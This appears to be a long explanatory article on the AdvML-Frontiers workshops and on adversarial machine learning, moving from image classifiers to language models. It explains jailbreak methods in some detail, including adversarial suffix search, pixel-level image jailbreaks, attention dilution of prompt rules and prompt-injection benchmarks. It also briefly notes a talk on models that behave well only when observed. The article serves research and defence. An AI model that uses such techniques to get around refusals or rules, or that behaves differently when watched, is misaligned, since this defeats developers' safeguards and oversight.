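# AdvML-Frontiers 2024: how a workshop series on adversarial machine learning turned to language and multimodal models

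## Adversarial machine learning and the workshops of 2022 and 2023

AdvML-Frontiers is a series of one-day workshops on adversarial machine learning, which studies how people can trick machine-learning models with deceptive inputs and how to build models that resist those inputs. The workshop met at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022 and 2023, and at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. Its calls for papers are a fair guide to what researchers in the area think is unsolved, because ICML (2023) asked workshops to focus more on new ideas and open problems than the main conference does.

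The 2024 call opened with large multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, typically images and text. Adversarial machine learning had developed around a much narrower problem, and most of its vocabulary still comes from that problem.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns a score for each label it knows. Researchers measure how wrong the classifier f is about an image with true label y by a loss, L(f(x), y), which is large when f gives the true label a low probability. Ordinary training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image. Among all changes d no larger than a small limit e, the attacker looks for the one that maximises

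L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e.

If f is correct on x but wrong on x + d, then x + d is an adversarial example. The bars around d denote its size, usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and e is roughly the size below which a person would not notice the change.

A simple classifier shows why such small changes can be enough. It multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. For one photograph of a cat, the total is 0.2. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.03, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0003, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.3 to −0.1, so the answer becomes "dog". Random noise of the same strength would typically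 shift the total by about 0.01, because most of the changes would cancel out.

Neural networks are not linear, but the trick works on them too. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss to find which direction of change in each pixel increases the loss, then moves every pixel by e in that direction. A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that runs on the same image ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

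### What the attacker knows

Robustness can only be judged against a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Biggio, a security researcher at the University of Cagliari and a keynote speaker at the 2022 workshop, sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to cause wrong answers, make the system unusable or obtain private information, and by whether the attacker tampers with a finished model's inputs or with its training data. In the toy case, the attacker wants a wrong answer and may change every pixel by 0.03. The attack is called white-box because the attacker knows all the weights.

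A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, but can still estimate the model's gradient. Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM researcher who helped organise all three workshops, explains how in slides at CSIRO (2022), Australia's national science agency. The attacker raises one pixel's value slightly and queries the model, lowers it and queries again, then divides the difference in loss by the difference between the two pixel values. On the toy classifier, 2,000 queries would recover the direction for every pixel.

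The other black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the real target. With images, this often works if the attacker will accept any wrong answer. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, more than 60% of the adversarial images also fooled other models, according to slides from a talk at CSIRO (2023). The figure was below 5% when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label.

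### Adversarial training and certified robustness

The classical defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, with θ for the model's parameters:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(f(x + d), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the developer alternates between the two: run PGD on each image in a training batch, update the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions, and repeat with the next batch.

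In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks and more than 64% under the weaker black-box and transfer attacks. On handwritten digits, the figures were above 89% and above 95%. The researchers also found that a network must be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

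Such percentages measure how a model performed against the attacks that were tried, and a better attack can lower them. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer for a given input. For the toy classifier, a change of at most e per pixel can shift the total by no more than 1,000 × 0.01 × e, or 10e, so a photograph with a total of 0.2 is safe for every e below 0.02 (the attack above used 0.03). The calculation is harder for deep networks. One widely used method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a vote, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how far the input could move before the result might change.

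### Language models and refusal

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Neither usually has a single correct label, but developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so an attack can count as successful if the model helps anyway. An input that causes this is called a jailbreak. Early jailbreaks required creative writing and worked unreliably, according to an online summary of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Researchers can also look for jailbreaks as they look for other adversarial examples, by choosing a forbidden answer as the target and searching for an input that makes it likely. The search is harder with text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, so a chatbot that accepts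 images is also open to the older attack on images.

### 2022: a general call and a programme about images

The first AdvML-Frontiers took place in Baltimore on 22 July 2022. Its organisers wanted to identify the limits of current methods and find new perspectives across theory, algorithms and applications (AdvML-Frontiers, *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2022). They also presented adversarial methods as useful for other purposes, such as making models fairer or easier to explain. A "Blue Sky" track accepted two-page papers on long-term problems, without the results usually required.

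The call listed 19 very general topics, such as mathematical foundations, metrics, optimisation methods, scalable algorithms, certification, fairness and "adversarial ML for good". It did not list computer vision or language, and the closest it came was deepfakes, given as an example under generative models. The entries on robustness certification and representation learning match word for word those in the call of an older workshop, AdvML (2020), which suggests that the organisers saw themselves as continuing an established agenda.

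The programme included a talk by Ajmal Mian of the University of Western Australia on perturbations of deep models, which ICML's *Adversarial attacks on deep learning* describes as "largely imperceptible to human observers". Atul Prakash of the University of Michigan discussed physical attacks on visual classifiers, and Joel Dapello of Harvard asked what engineers could learn from the primate brain about recognising objects. One contributed talk compared how patches, convolution and attention, three building blocks of image networks, affect robustness. Posters covered attacks on vision transformers, failures of adversarial training, and the use of robust classifiers to improve generated images.

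The call did not need to mention vision because nearly everybody took it for granted. Organisers of some earlier workshops had named it explicitly. The list in TSRML's *Related Workshops* includes adversarial workshops at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020 and 2021, both with "computer vision" in their titles.

Other parts of the programme covered robotics, reinforcement learning and graph data. Yang Liu, Yatong Chen, Zeyu Tang and Kun Zhang won the best paper award for *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021). In their setting, each input belongs to a rational person who wants a favourable decision, such as a loan applicant, and who changes what they can once they know how the classifier decides. Deploying the classifier therefore makes the population differ from the one it was trained on. They argue that people may well move into the regions where the classifier's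 loss is already high. Someone who should be refused, for example, has reason to become more like the cases that the model wrongly approves.

The winning paper's problem, known as strategic classification, is mathematically close to an attack, although no one involved need be malicious. Someone spends money or effort to alter an input and so change a model's output. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) treats strategic classification and adversarial machine learning as having the same core.

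The other exception was "Self-Destructing Models: Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses in Foundation Models", a poster by Eric Mitchell, Peter Henderson and three colleagues. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The poster dealt with the danger that someone would put a capable model to harmful use, which can happen without the model misreading an image. It looks more important now than it probably did then, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

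### 2023: the classical defence revised

The second edition met in Honolulu on 28 July 2023. In their description in ICML's *Workshops* (2023), the organisers said they would expand the themes because the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and ChatGPT, had become popular. Their examples included adversarial methods for prompt learning, countering fake images and texts made by AI, debugging models and data together, and "green" methods with a lower environmental impact. The description includes the phrase "we propose a new edition", so it was probably written for the application, which was due by 16 February 2023, about eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release.

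The best paper award at AdvML-Frontiers'23 went to Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre, George Pappas, Hamed Hassani and Volkan Cevher for a paper that tried to fix adversarial training and did not concern chatbots (EPFL, *Best paper award for LIONS @ AdvML-Frontiers'23*, 2023). In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point to a plateau on public leaderboards and a growing number of ad hoc fixes. They trace both to a flaw in the min-max problem as people solve it in practice.

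The attacker and defender ultimately care about the classification error, which is one if the model's answer is wrong and zero if it is right. Because this error jumps between two values, it has no useful gradient. Researchers therefore replace it with a smooth surrogate, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. The attacker tries to increase this surrogate and the defender tries to decrease it, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and the game is zero-sum.

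The substitution is sound for the defender because the surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so lowering the surrogate limits the error. It guarantees the attacker nothing, because the surrogate can rise while the error stays at zero. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs, shown here for ten classes. In the first, the true class gets probability 0.11, one wrong class gets 0.09 and the rest get 0.10 each. The answer is right, but the cross-entropy is about 2.21. In the second, the true class gets 0.49 and a wrong class gets 0.51. The answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker maximising cross-entropy therefore prefers the first output and misses the adversarial example, and a defender who trains against that attacker trains on the wrong inputs.

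The remedy is to give the attacker and defender different objectives. The defender keeps the cross-entropy, while the attacker maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true one. The authors' algorithm, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin. If that margin is above zero, the wrong class beats the true one and the attack has succeeded. The authors prove that if the largest possible margin is zero or below, no adversarial example exists within the limit.

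The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network don't guarantee. The method corrects the attacker's objective, but the search can still fall short of the maximum. The method also needs one search per wrong class, which means nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on a task with a thousand classes.

The tests used CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel, about the same as the 0.03 in the toy case. They focused on robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. The table gives the percentage of test images that ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, classified correctly at its best checkpoint and at the end of training. MART is an earlier refinement of adversarial training, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

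| Training method in Robey and colleagues | No attack (best / last) | 10-step PGD (best / last) | APGD (best / last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10-step PGD | 83.7 / 83.2 | 46.7 / 39.9 | 44.4 / 42.6 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 / 77.2 | 49.1 / 41.1 | 45.0 / 42.9 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.7 / 45.4 | 44.3 / 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 / 81.7 | 50.0 / 48.7 | 45.3 / 45.3 |

Training with BETA nearly removes the late drop in robust accuracy. It brings little or no gain at the best checkpoint, which a developer can already get by stopping training early. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate. Their curves are consistent with this, but they come from one kind of network on one small dataset.

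BETA performed about as well as AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, which combines four attacks with several restarts. On each of nine leading models from the RobustBench leaderboard, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's estimate. The strongest of the nine kept 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reported six years earlier. A change that people can barely see still defeated that model on about three images in ten.

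At the same workshop, *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* (Gao, 2023) also used a margin loss. It treated adversarial training as a game in which one player moves first, and showed that a margin loss leads to the best attainable accuracy under attack. The non-zero-sum argument appeared at a main conference, ICLR, in 2024, and is the subject of a chapter in Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

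### 2023: chatbots on the same programme

In an afternoon talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Kolter described strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training. The strings were found on open models and also worked on commercial ones. Kolter called this transfer the most surprising part. It was surprising given the earlier image results, because forcing a chatbot to comply is closer to a targeted attack, and targeted attacks on image models had transferred in fewer than one case in twenty.

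Lea Schönherr of the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany looked further ahead, to assistants that take in documents, images, audio and video. The abstract in AdvML-Frontiers' *Speaker Details* describes two dangers. The first is malicious input, which can get past a model's content filters or extract private information from it, and each added kind of input, such as speech, gives attackers another way in. The second is that attackers can use a model that is working as intended to generate voices, pictures and text that people cannot tell from the real thing, and use these for fraud and impersonation.

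The contributed papers had also shifted toward language and multimodal models. One talk showed that adversarial images can jailbreak a chatbot that accepts pictures. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Chao and colleagues (2023) searched for adversarial prompts without access to a model's internals. These prompts, used alone or placed before an innocent request, can make an image generator draw a chosen object or a language model produce improbable text. Other posters covered phishing, the detection of watermarked models, and hidden triggers in the examples a user gives a language model. A Blue Sky talk, "Deceptive Alignment Monitoring", addressed the AI safety problem of a model that behaves well under observation but has different aims.

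Some of the work on language, however, concerned models other than chatbots. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* dealt with BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that developers adapt to tasks such as sorting text into categories. It addressed the classical problem of small changes to the input that produce wrong answers. Much of the remaining programme, including papers on certification, poisoned training data and graph networks, would also have fitted the 2022 edition.

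The talks by the two winners of the workshop's prizes for young researchers were split the same way. Tianlong Chen's, *How Does an Appropriate Sparsity Benefit Robustness?* (2023), was about whether networks with fewer connections resist attack better. Vikash Sehwag spoke on *Uncovering and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Large-scale Generative Models*.

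## The 2024 call for papers and its programme

In 2024 the organisers centred the workshop on newer models. They wrote in AdvML-Frontiers' *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) that the field had "embarked on a new era", mainly because of large multimodal models (LMMs). They divided the new work into "AdvML for LMMs", which covers attacks on these models and defences for them, and "LMMs for AdvML", which covers using them as tools, for example to find attacks on other systems.

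Other organisers were also turning to language and multimodal models. A separate workshop on adversarial machine learning at CVPR 2024 opened its call for papers with foundation models, and its invited speakers included Kolter.

### Tracks and topics

The 2024 call had three tracks, each with a six-page limit. One was for regular papers. Another combined Blue Sky ideas with position papers, so it accepted both long-term proposals and arguments about current debates. The last was for demonstrations of working systems and had no counterpart in the 2022 call.

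The workshop was non-archival, so accepted papers did not enter any proceedings and authors could submit the same work elsewhere, including to NeurIPS. This suits early results, but it also makes the programme better evidence of what researchers were working on by the deadline of 30 August 2024 than of which results have held up.

The organisers reused much of the 2022 topic list in 2024, so the two lists can be compared line by line. The table shortens the wording.

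| Status | Topics |
|---|---|
| New in 2024 (8) | Threats to LMMs; cross-modal vulnerabilities; defences and adversarial training for LMMs; ethical implications; privacy and security; attacks and defences aided by LMMs; offensive use of LMMs in security; novel applications in both directions |
| Kept from 2022 (12) | Mathematical foundations; metrics; optimisation; theory; data; scalable algorithms; real-world attacks and defences; provably robust methods; new applications; explainability; fairness; adversarial ML for good |
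| Dropped after 2022 (7) | Foundations inspired by neurobiology; certification and verification; generative models such as deepfakes; representation learning; distributed adversarial ML; transfer learning and multi-agent adaptation; risk assessment |

The call lists eight new topics first, all of which name LMMs, followed by twelve topics in their 2022 wording. The organisers did not rewrite the older topics for the new models, so authors had to work out what "metrics" or "provably robust" should mean for a chatbot that accepts images.

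Some of the new entries adapt familiar problems, such as adversarial training for LMMs, which applies the classical defence to a larger model. Cross-modal vulnerabilities are newer because they arise from combining types of input. For example, a model might refuse a typed request but comply when the same words appear in an image. The privacy entry includes techniques with opposing aims, such as membership inference (judging from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data) and machine unlearning (changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data).

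Some of the seven deleted topics were still covered elsewhere in the list. Certification was no longer a separate topic, but the list kept "provably robust" methods, which had appeared alongside it in 2022. Authors also kept submitting such work. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Jindal, Bhardwaj and Kumari, 2024) reviewed the voting method of certification and its difficulties. Generative models lost their own line because they now filled the top of the list. Neurobiology is a clearer loss. It had a keynote in 2022 and a short talk in 2023 on how neuroscience could help build more robust networks.

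The call doesn't use the words "jailbreak" or "alignment", which a reader in 2024 might have expected. The organisers can't have overlooked the first, since a contributed talk in 2023 had it in the title. The phrase "adversarial threats on LMMs" is broad enough to include jailbreaks, and it keeps the language of the older field, in which some people attack models and others defend them. Alignment researchers study the wider question of whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, which arises even when nobody is attacking it.

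### What the programme contained

Organisers may not get the papers their call asks for, so the count below covers accepted papers. It includes a paper if it deals with a large language model, or with a generative foundation model that handles language or several kinds of data. It excludes papers on older language systems such as machine translation. The 2022 and 2023 counts are based on paper titles in the AdvML-Frontiers and ICML programmes, with duplicate entries removed.

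| Edition | Accepted papers | Language or multimodal generative models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 1 | 2% |
| 2023 | 88 | 7 | 8% |
| 2024 | 31 | at least 5 | at least 16% |

The 2022 paper is the poster on self-destructing models. Counting the three borderline titles from 2023, which are on other language systems, would raise that year's total only to ten.

The 2024 figure is a minimum, and the true share could be far higher. The schedule in NeurIPS's *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers)* lists authors without titles, so the figure counts only the five papers that can be identified with reasonable confidence. They concern prompt injection, the logic of jailbreaks, a defence against jailbreaks, the transfer of image jailbreaks between models, and watermarks in generated text. Even this minimum is twice the previous year's share, although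 the numbers are so small that two or three papers make a visible difference.

The organisers' research interests also affect the programme. At least three of the 31 entries have an organiser among their authors, including the paper on the logic of jailbreaks, which Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania co-wrote.

The list of speakers changed before the workshop. The workshop's website listed Eleni Triantafillou of Google, Franziska Boenisch of CISPA, Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon and Alina Oprea of Northeastern. The NeurIPS schedule lists keynotes by Triantafillou, Alvaro Velasquez of the US defence research agency DARPA, and Cornelia Caragea of the University of Illinois Chicago. The website was never updated to match, and its schedule still reads "To be determined". The NeurIPS schedule also includes eight contributed talks and two talks by winners of the prize for young researchers.

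The series does not seem to have held a fourth edition. On 22 June 2026, its website still showed the 2024 workshop, held in Vancouver eighteen months earlier.

### Theory: jailbreaks as broken rules

Classical theory starts with a limit e on the size of a change to the input. It fits jailbreaks badly, because the attacker can write anything and has no reason to keep the text close to a harmless original. A theory of jailbreaks needs another definition of failure.

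In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a system that should follow the rules in its prompt, and a jailbreak as an input that stops it from following them. They formalise this in propositional Horn logic, in which every rule has the form "if P and Q, then R" and every statement is either true or false.

Suppose a bank gives its assistant two rules:

1. If the user is unverified and asks for a balance, the request is restricted.
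2. If the request is restricted, refuse.

The model starts with the facts that the user is unverified and has asked for a balance. The first rule applies, so the model adds "the request is restricted" to these facts. In the next step, the second rule applies and the model adds "refuse". The rules then produce no new facts, so the inference stops.

Correct inference of this kind requires the model to keep every fact it has established, apply every rule whose conditions hold, and add nothing that the rules don't support. The attacker can target any of these requirements by trying to make the model lose the fact that the user is unverified, skip the rule about refusing, or conclude without support from any rule that it may disclose the balance.

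Xue and colleagues prove that a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out these steps correctly. They also prove that an attacker can mislead it by adding text to the prompt, so a model that is able to follow its rules may still be open to attack.

Part of the reason is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a transformer's input counts. Attention gives each part a score and divides a fixed total among the parts in proportion to exp(score). In a simplified case, the rule about refusing has a score of 4 and nine other parts of the prompt have a score of 0. The rule receives exp(4) / (exp(4) + 9), or about 86% of the attention. If the attacker adds one piece of text with a score of 7, the rule's share falls to about 5%, so it has almost no effect on the answer even though it is still in the prompt, unchanged.

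The attacks that Xue and colleagues derived from the theory also worked on models that had learned rule-following from data. This matters because a proof about a hand-built network might depend on how it was built. The evidence is weaker for full-size language models. Known jailbreaks produce attention patterns that resemble those in the theory, but Xue and colleagues call this connection "only correlational" and warn against drawing firm conclusions about large models from small ones.

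The logic also has no direct way to express "for all" or "there exists", so a rule such as "never show any customer another customer's account" would have to be written out case by case. A more serious limit for an account of jailbreaks is that *Logicbreaks* covers only rules stated in the prompt. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon usually does so because of its training, not because of a written rule. The theory therefore fits attacks on a company's instructions to its assistant better than attacks on safety training, which cause most of the concern about jailbreaks.

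### Metrics: what counts as a successful attack

The organisers also kept "metrics and their interconnections" from 2022. The basic measurement was easy for image classifiers, because a program could compare the model's answer with the true label, but finding a strong enough attack was hard.

Two months after the Vancouver workshop, the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argued that progress had been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and that work on language models faced problems that were less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author known for breaking published defences, presented the field's history as "a cautionary tale" in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

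The complaint about definitions is clearest in comparison with the classical formula, where success meant a wrong label, the limit e bounded the attack, and researchers tested on a fixed set of images. For a chatbot, someone has to decide which answers are harmful, the attacker's text has no natural limit, and the relevant data may be most of the internet. These gaps make defences harder to build. For example, without a limit on the attack, it is unclear what a certified defence should guarantee.

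Rando and colleagues apply the argument to six areas: jailbreaks, models that resist harmful retraining, poisoned data and hidden triggers, prompt injection, membership inference, and unlearning. The only poster on foundation models in 2022 was about models that resist harmful retraining.

They point out that judging an attack now requires careful assessment, often by people, of the harm in a written answer. A model may agree to help and then give useless instructions. Small errors in judging such answers can badly distort the measured success rate, and the distortion is greater when the defence is better, because fewer attacks really succeed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and that an automatic judge correctly marks all 20 as successes but also wrongly marks 5% of the 980 failures. The 49 false successes raise the reported rate to 6.9%, when the true rate is 2%.

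The argument is convincing for jailbreaks. It is weaker for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, because researchers can often plant a specific instruction and check whether the model carries it out. *LLM-PIRATE* (Ramakrishna, Majmudar and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Vancouver workshop, takes a similar approach. It introduces a test set for instructions hidden in retrieved information and reports high attack success rates in most of the leading models tested.

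A clear test can still give a misleading total. *LivePI*, a 2026 benchmark, plants instructions in the channels that AI agents use, such as an email that the user has asked the agent to summarise. Across five recent models, the total attack success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, but the results include a rate of 100% for instructions planted in group chats. The total can therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can post in a group chat.

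Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50). Cutting the rate to 1% per attempt would still leave about a 40% chance.

This result depends on the assumption of independence. A 5% average can arise in different ways, and the following table gives the expected share of harmful requests that get through at least once in each case.

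| How the 5% average arises | 1 try each | 10 tries each | 50 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance on each try | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Half have a 10% chance on each try, half never succeed | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| One request in twenty always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A single average cannot distinguish these cases, even though the first developer has a far bigger problem than the last. Researchers would need to report results for each request over many tries, and say how many tries they allowed. The stronger tests of image classifiers already worked roughly this way. AutoAttack, for example, counts an image as safe only if all its attacks fail.

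Repeated tries also give the defender a chance to intervene, which the classical problem did not. A company that runs a chatbot can notice suspicious requests and block the account after the fifth of 50, which would reduce the attacker's chance of success in the first row of the table from 92% to about 23%. That protection disappears if the attacker can practise on a copy of the model or open new accounts. So the safety of a monitored service does not depend only on how hard it is to make the model itself robust, which is what Rando and colleagues mostly have in mind.

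### The ethics of publishing attacks

The topics listed in the 2024 call included the ethical implications of adversarial machine learning and the offensive use of large multimodal models. The call had no rule about warning a developer before presenting an attack on its model.

The case for publishing attacks is that defences have often looked strong until someone tried a better attack, and outsiders can't check a developer's claim of safety without knowing what to try. If a weakness were kept secret, only the developer and any attackers who had found it themselves would know about it. Ramakrishna and colleagues promised to release their test set and the code for *LLM-PIRATE* so that others could measure the same risk.

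Those who favour restraint can answer that publishing an attack is now riskier. Criminals had little use for a method that made a laboratory classifier mistake a cat for a dog, but anyone who can copy and paste can use a working jailbreak. If the jailbreak transfers to other models, one publication exposes several companies' models.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise used in computer security: whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows some time for a repair and then publishes. Kolter and his co-authors followed a version of it in 2023, telling the affected companies about their transferable jailbreaks before releasing the paper. But the companies could quickly block only the particular strings, and the paper included a method for searching for new ones. Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has a definite fix, and a general weakness in how models are trained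 to refuse may not have one.

Researchers can still publish some parts of their work and withhold others. The theory in *Logicbreaks* explains a weakness without listing harmful prompts, and a benchmark can use harmless target actions in place of real theft. Withholding the strongest working examples makes the result somewhat harder for other researchers to reproduce, a difficulty that Rando and colleagues list among the field's existing problems. Deciding how much to publish is hardest for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can release a repaired version but can't recall the copies already in use.

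## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial images since 2023

### Suffixes that make a chatbot agree

The transferable jailbreaks that Kolter described at the 2023 workshop come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues. The attacker adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a forbidden request. A program searches for the suffix, which usually looks like gibberish.

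The search needs a score to improve. The obvious candidate is the probability of a complete harmful answer, but most requests have many possible answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them would probably not help with the next request. Zou and colleagues aimed only at the opening of the reply, in which the model agrees and restates the request. If x is the whole input and t₁, …, t_H are the tokens of that opening, the attacker minimises

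−log p(t₁, …, t_H | x).

Here p is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. If the model would open its reply this way one time in a million, the loss is 13.8. If it would do so half the time, the loss is 0.7. The objective ignores the rest of the reply because a language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so once a reply begins by agreeing, the most likely continuation is often the requested help.

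PGD could minimise this loss directly for an image, but an attacker working with text has to replace whole tokens. The gradient predicts the effect of small changes, so it is unreliable for changes that large. Trying every combination is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens. Zou and colleagues used the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, then measured each candidate's actual effect on the loss. On Llama 2, an open chatbot from Meta, one suffix found this way worked on 84% of 100 new requests, compared with 35% for the best earlier method.

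Suffixes built on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco worked surprisingly well on commercial chatbots. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that succeeded on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With one suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
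| Best of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the attacker gets several tries at each request, so the result partly reflects persistence. An answer also counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, even if the answer wasn't useful. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and may share its weaknesses. Nearly all the attacks failed on Claude 2, so they did not transfer reliably to every model.

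### Images restore the small step

When a chatbot accepts images, attackers can again manipulate pixels. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) ran ordinary PGD on an image to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The image brought out similar sentences, as they expected, but it also made the model comply with requests on quite different subjects, including violent crime.

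Their main target was MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model. They paired each image with 40 harmful instructions and checked ten answers to each by hand. With an unaltered picture, the model gave harmful answers to 26% of requests for attacks on identity groups and 50% of those about violence or crime. Changing each pixel by at most 16/255 raised the figures to 62% and 80%. The increases matter more than the totals because MiniGPT-4 refused rather little to begin with.

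Qi and colleagues also ran a text attack with the same objective. It needed about 12 times the computation and was weaker in every category. Part of that gap may come from the search method, an older one that Zou and colleagues soon improved on. Qi and colleagues cautioned that better text searches might narrow the gap.

The classical defences are poorly suited to this attack. Adversarial training takes a great deal of compute for models of this size, and certified robustness usually assumes a fixed set of labels. Both also assume that the attacker changes the image only slightly, but someone uploading their own picture can change it as much as they like. Qi and colleagues instead tried cleaning the image by adding noise and having an image generator restore a normal-looking picture. In a separate test of toxic language, the attack had raised the share of toxic outputs from 35% to 54%, and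 cleaning at a medium noise level brought it back down to 38%. An attacker who designs the image to survive cleaning might do better.

### Image jailbreaks rarely transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 open models and found that image jailbreaks hardly transferred between them. By 2024 there had been good reason to expect that they would, because adversarial images transferred between classifiers and adversarial suffixes transferred between chatbots. Such transfer would let an attacker build an image on an open model and use it against a commercial one. An earlier version of this work appears to have been on the 2024 workshop's programme.

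A typical vision-language model combines an image encoder that turns the picture into numbers, a language model, and a small connector that translates between the two. The researchers varied all three parts. They optimised images against 30 models one at a time and against three groups of eight, then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how harmful and useful the answers were.

The images jailbroke every attacked model, and jailbreaking eight at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. But they had almost no effect on models outside the attacked set, even those that shared an encoder or language model with an attacked one. Safety training made no visible difference.

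The exceptions were closely related models. When two models started from identical parts and one then received extra training data, an image optimised against the first raised the second's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model reached about 87.5%. Further training on the same data weakened the effect. After three passes instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% for an unattacked model. An image optimised against eight models closely related to a target worked almost perfectly on the target, except when the target's connector had been through a separate first stage of training.

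That exception suggests that the connector matters a lot, because two models can share an encoder and a language model and still pass images between them differently. Schaeffer and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. A 20-token suffix has about 10^100 possible values, while the images in their study had about 10^2,000,000. A search over that many images can find one that exploits quirks of the attacked models, even when there are eight of them, without finding a weakness that other models share. Zou and colleagues had seen a milder version of this with text, where running the search for too long sometimes made suffixes transfer less well.

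Qi and colleagues did report some transfer, but they measured toxic language. An image built on MiniGPT-4 raised a Llama 2-based model's share of toxic outputs from 9% to 18%. Getting a model to produce toxic language is easier than getting it to give detailed help with a crime, so the two results are compatible.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out transferable image jailbreaks, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches. Their result is reassuring for a company that keeps its model private, but much less so for one that lightly retrains a public model, because an attacker can download the original and its relatives. It also doesn't cover simpler tricks, such as writing a forbidden request inside a picture.

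### Defending one narrow subject

Developers usually want a model to refuse many kinds of request, and the borders between them are disputed. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, a paper accepted at the 2024 workshop, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether preventing jailbreaks becomes manageable if the model has to refuse only one thing, help with making a bomb. They counted an answer as a failure only if it went well beyond Wikipedia and contained enough practical detail to build a lethal device.

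People judged the answers. If an automatic judge had been used, a developer could have installed the same judge as a filter and had a perfect defence by definition.

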